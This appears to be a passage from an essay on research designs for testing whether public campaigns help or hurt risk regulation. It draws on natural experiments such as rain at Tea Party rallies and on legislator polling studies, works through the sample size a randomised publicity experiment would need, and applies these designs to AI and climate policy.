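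To study how attention affects slow outcomes such as laws, researchers need differences in coverage that last. Snyder and Strömberg used one such difference in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*. Local American newspapers cover a member of Congress less when their circulation areas match the congressional district poorly, and redrawing the district's boundaries changes the match without changing the problems voters face. Less coverage left voters knowing less about their representatives and also affected politicians' behaviour and policy. But this method measures attention to a politician, and it would be difficult to adapt to a single risk.

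### Rain on the day of a rally

The Tea Party, the conservative movement that later helped to defeat the climate bill, held rallies in over 500 places on 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns are due. Because the date was fixed, organisers could not wait for a dry day. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 drier ones, adjusting for how often it usually rains in each county in April. Rain cut attendance by about half.

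The effects were still visible at the congressional elections 19 months later. The share of all residents who voted Republican averaged 15%, and was about 1 point higher in the dry counties. Each additional protester was associated with about 12 more Republican votes, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 21. In October 2010, people in dry districts were about 6 points more likely to strongly support the Tea Party. Members of Congress from those districts took the conservative side on about one more of the 24 votes that a conservative group scored that year. When the researchers repeated the analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, no date produced as large an overall effect.

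The comparison of Tea Party rallies in rainy and dry areas is strong evidence that protest can change elections and lawmakers' votes. The estimate of 12 votes per protester is less secure because rain, besides lowering attendance, may make a rally duller for those who attend and keep reporters away. Newspapers in rainy areas printed 20 to 25% fewer articles about the Tea Party that week.

Madestam and colleagues found little sign that the rallies raised or lowered the Democratic vote, which counts against a strong local backlash. Their comparison of rainy and dry counties could not detect a national backlash, because Democrats who saw the rallies on television and disliked them would have reacted alike in both. The opinion survey had about 1,140 respondents, too few to show reliably whether Republicans and Democrats reacted in opposite ways.

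Fabel and colleagues have already used rain to study Germany's school strikes. AI protests have been too small and too few for this method. One wet afternoon in one city gives researchers nothing to compare, so they would need hundreds of outdoor rallies on a date set in advance. The campaign against data centres has enough supporters, but it often works through council meetings, petitions and local ballots, which rain hardly affects. Neighbouring counties also tend to get wet together, so 2,758 counties provide far less information than 2,758 independent observations would. Madestam and colleagues allowed for this by treating counties in the same state as related when calculating their margins of error.

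### Telling legislators what their voters think

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Because these legislators were chosen at random, differences in party or diligence are unlikely to explain the effect.

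But legislators talk to each other, and one who received the results may have shown them to a colleague who hadn't. This would make the two halves more alike and hide part of the effect. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the total effect was about twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. Coppock (2016) then disclosed a coding error and no longer found enough evidence that second-hand information had changed any votes. The correction did not concern Butler and Nickerson's original finding.

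A related experiment tested organised pressure instead of information. In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) reported that legislators who received at least one phone call from a constituent in favour of a bill were 11 to 12% more likely to support it.

Neither experiment measured the effect of mass attention, because the public's level of interest didn't depend on which legislators got the letters or calls. Butler and Nickerson tested only whether knowing public opinion changes a legislator's vote. That matters to both sides, because campaigners may not need a march if a mailed poll can change votes, but the poll is useful only if people have formed an opinion.

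An AI version could test Leicht's prediction that politicians give less weight to public opinion when they believe someone organised it. Before a vote on compulsory safety tests, researchers could send a third of a state's legislators a poll of their own district. Another third would get the same poll with a truthful note that a safety charity had paid for a campaign there, and the rest would get nothing. New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so the researchers would probably need several states. Both sides would also have to agree on the poll's wording beforehand, to avoid conflicting polls like those on California's SB 1047.

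The experiment would probably show a smaller effect for climate change. American legislators already know roughly where their voters and their party stand on it, so a letter could tell them little that is new.

### How large a publicity experiment would have to be

Critics of publicity worry most about the party gap, which none of these studies measured. A direct test would choose regions at random, run a publicity campaign about a risk in half of them and then ask people in all of them the same question. Suppose researchers want to detect a 5-point widening, for instance from a gap of 20 points to one of 25. They would have to interview four groups, Republicans and Democrats in regions with the campaign and in regions without it. The effect on the gap is:

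effect = (D₁ − R₁) − (D₀ − R₀)

D and R are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who call the risk serious. The 1 stands for regions with the campaign and the 0 for regions without it.

Every share in the formula contains some chance error. With n people in a group and a share near 50%, the variance of that error is 0.25/n. Four such variances add up to 1/n, so the standard error of the effect, its typical chance error, is 1/√n. The usual 5% two-sided test requires an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all:

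0.05 = 2.8/√n, so n = (2.8/0.05)² ≈ 3,140

The four groups together need about 12,560 interviews. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has 250 in each group and could reliably detect only changes of about 18 points or more. For comparison, the swing between the parties in Pew's AI series from 2023 to 2026 was 20 points.

This calculation assumes that every interview is independent. People in the same region share newspapers, employers and politicians, so their answers are related. If a popular governor in one campaign region attacks AI companies, hundreds of respondents there may change their answers for the same reason, and interviewing hundreds more will not reveal what they would have said without the governor. Suppose that such local causes make the party gap vary between regions with a standard deviation of 5 points. The number of interviews then depends heavily on the number of regions:

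| Regions, half of them with the campaign | Interviews needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|
| No regional differences | 12,560 |
| 200 | About 14,900 |
| 40 | About 58,400 |
| 30 | No number is enough |

With 30 regions, the differences between them create too much uncertainty for the test, even if researchers interview everybody. Adding regions helps much more than adding respondents. Interviewing the same people before and after the campaign would also help, because regions probably differ less in how fast their gap changes than in how wide it is.

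The campaign must also reach enough people. If only a third of residents notice it, the gap among them has to widen by 15 points to move the regional average by 5. Online videos would also reach people in regions meant to go without the campaign. If the president mocked the campaign on national television, people in both sets of regions would hear him, so comparing the regions would not measure the effect of the party cue that critics fear most. An obscure risk would therefore suit the design better than AI or climate change, although the results might not apply to risks that are already widely debated.

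### A panel of risks chosen without regard to fame

An experiment on a short campaign can't show whether a law lasts thirty years. Researchers could learn more from a panel, a set of risks they follow year after year, provided they don't pick the risks everyone remembers. They might draw 60 risks at random from lists that experts compiled before anyone knew which risks would become famous. The EPA's 1987 ranking of 31 environmental problems is one such list, and governments' registers of possible national emergencies could supply others.

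For each risk they would record four things every year:

- attention, from news stories, searches and surveys of awareness
- spending, public and private, with the number of full-time staff
- laws that legislatures considered, passed, funded, weakened or repealed
- the party gap, from a survey question with fixed wording

They would also need estimates of how severe each risk is, from experts who have not seen the attention figures.

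Asteroids belong on such a list because neither party has made them a cause. They also show why the panel needs to record more than the laws passed. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across within 15 years, and NASA missed that target by a wide margin. A researcher who counted only laws would record this as a success achieved without much public attention. The panel would also include dangers that experts worried about but nobody addressed, which Bazelon and Yglesias's argument for "Secret Congress" leaves out.

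Measuring the party gap on obscure risks is awkward, because pollsters rarely ask about them and people who have never heard of a danger may answer at random. Explaining the danger first would create some of the attention the researchers want to measure. The survey's cost is manageable, though. If each person answered questions about ten of the 60 risks, 6,000 interviews a year would provide 500 Republicans and 500 Democrats for each risk. The margin of error on each gap would be about 6 points, so the survey could track large changes over several years but not small ones from year to year.

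With these records, researchers could compare each risk with itself over time, as Best did with diseases. They could also check which change came first, as Merkley and Stecula did with party cues and climate scepticism. An accident could still raise both attention and spending without one causing the other, so researchers could use Eisensee and Strömberg's method and compare accidents in busy news weeks with similar ones in quiet weeks. To study how long laws last, they would have to compare laws with similar costs and majorities, because the Energy Act and the Inflation Reduction Act differed in both.

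### Results that should change minds

People who favour public campaigns should become less confident if:

- a randomised campaign widens the party gap by at least 5 points and the gap is still wider a year later
- equally severe risks receive as much money and as many laws when the public has not heard of them
- legislators ignore a poll once they learn that a campaign group paid to influence opinion in their district
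- laws that passed amid heavy publicity are shorter-lived than quiet laws with similar costs and majorities

People who favour quiet work should become less confident if:

- a randomised campaign raises support for a measure in both parties, and the margin of error rules out a 5-point widening of the gap
- most of the severe but obscure risks in the panel receive neither money nor a law
- lobbies weaken obscure laws more often than rival parties repeal famous ones
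- money that follows publicity goes mainly to projects that independent experts rate highly

The margin of error matters because a small study can easily find "no significant effect" on the party gap even when the gap has widened a good deal. The two sides should also agree on the tests and thresholds before anyone collects the data. Otherwise Leicht could dismiss a successful campaign as unusually well run, and Trippenbach's group could dismiss a failed one as badly run.

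How much a result matters to someone depends partly on the timescale they have in mind. A person who expects dangerous AI within five years has little reason to care whether a law lasts for thirty, and may accept a wider gap between the parties in exchange for faster action. Someone who expects climate policy to take most of a century should care much more about whether laws last.

Another election victory for candidates who criticise AI companies would be weak evidence that publicity helps, because they might have won anyway, and it would be equally weak evidence of publicity backfiring if another bill failed.

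### What no study can supply

Researchers can observe laws, budgets and opinions, but they can't run repeated trials to see whether the laws and budgets prevented a rare catastrophe. Suppose a risk has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a campaign cuts that to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is about 90% without the campaign and 95% with it, so ten safe years would be very weak evidence that the campaign worked, even though it had halved the danger. Anyone who treats a new law or a larger research budget as progress therefore relies on a separate argument that it makes the catastrophe less likely.

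No one can observe how events would have gone without the campaign. Comparisons between countries help a little, but ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 reached most of the world within months, so there is no unaffected country to use as a comparison. Historians can use dates to rule out some explanations. For example, the British government announced its AI taskforce before the open letter, so the letter can't have prompted the announcement. But they cannot find out what the taskforce would have become without the letter.
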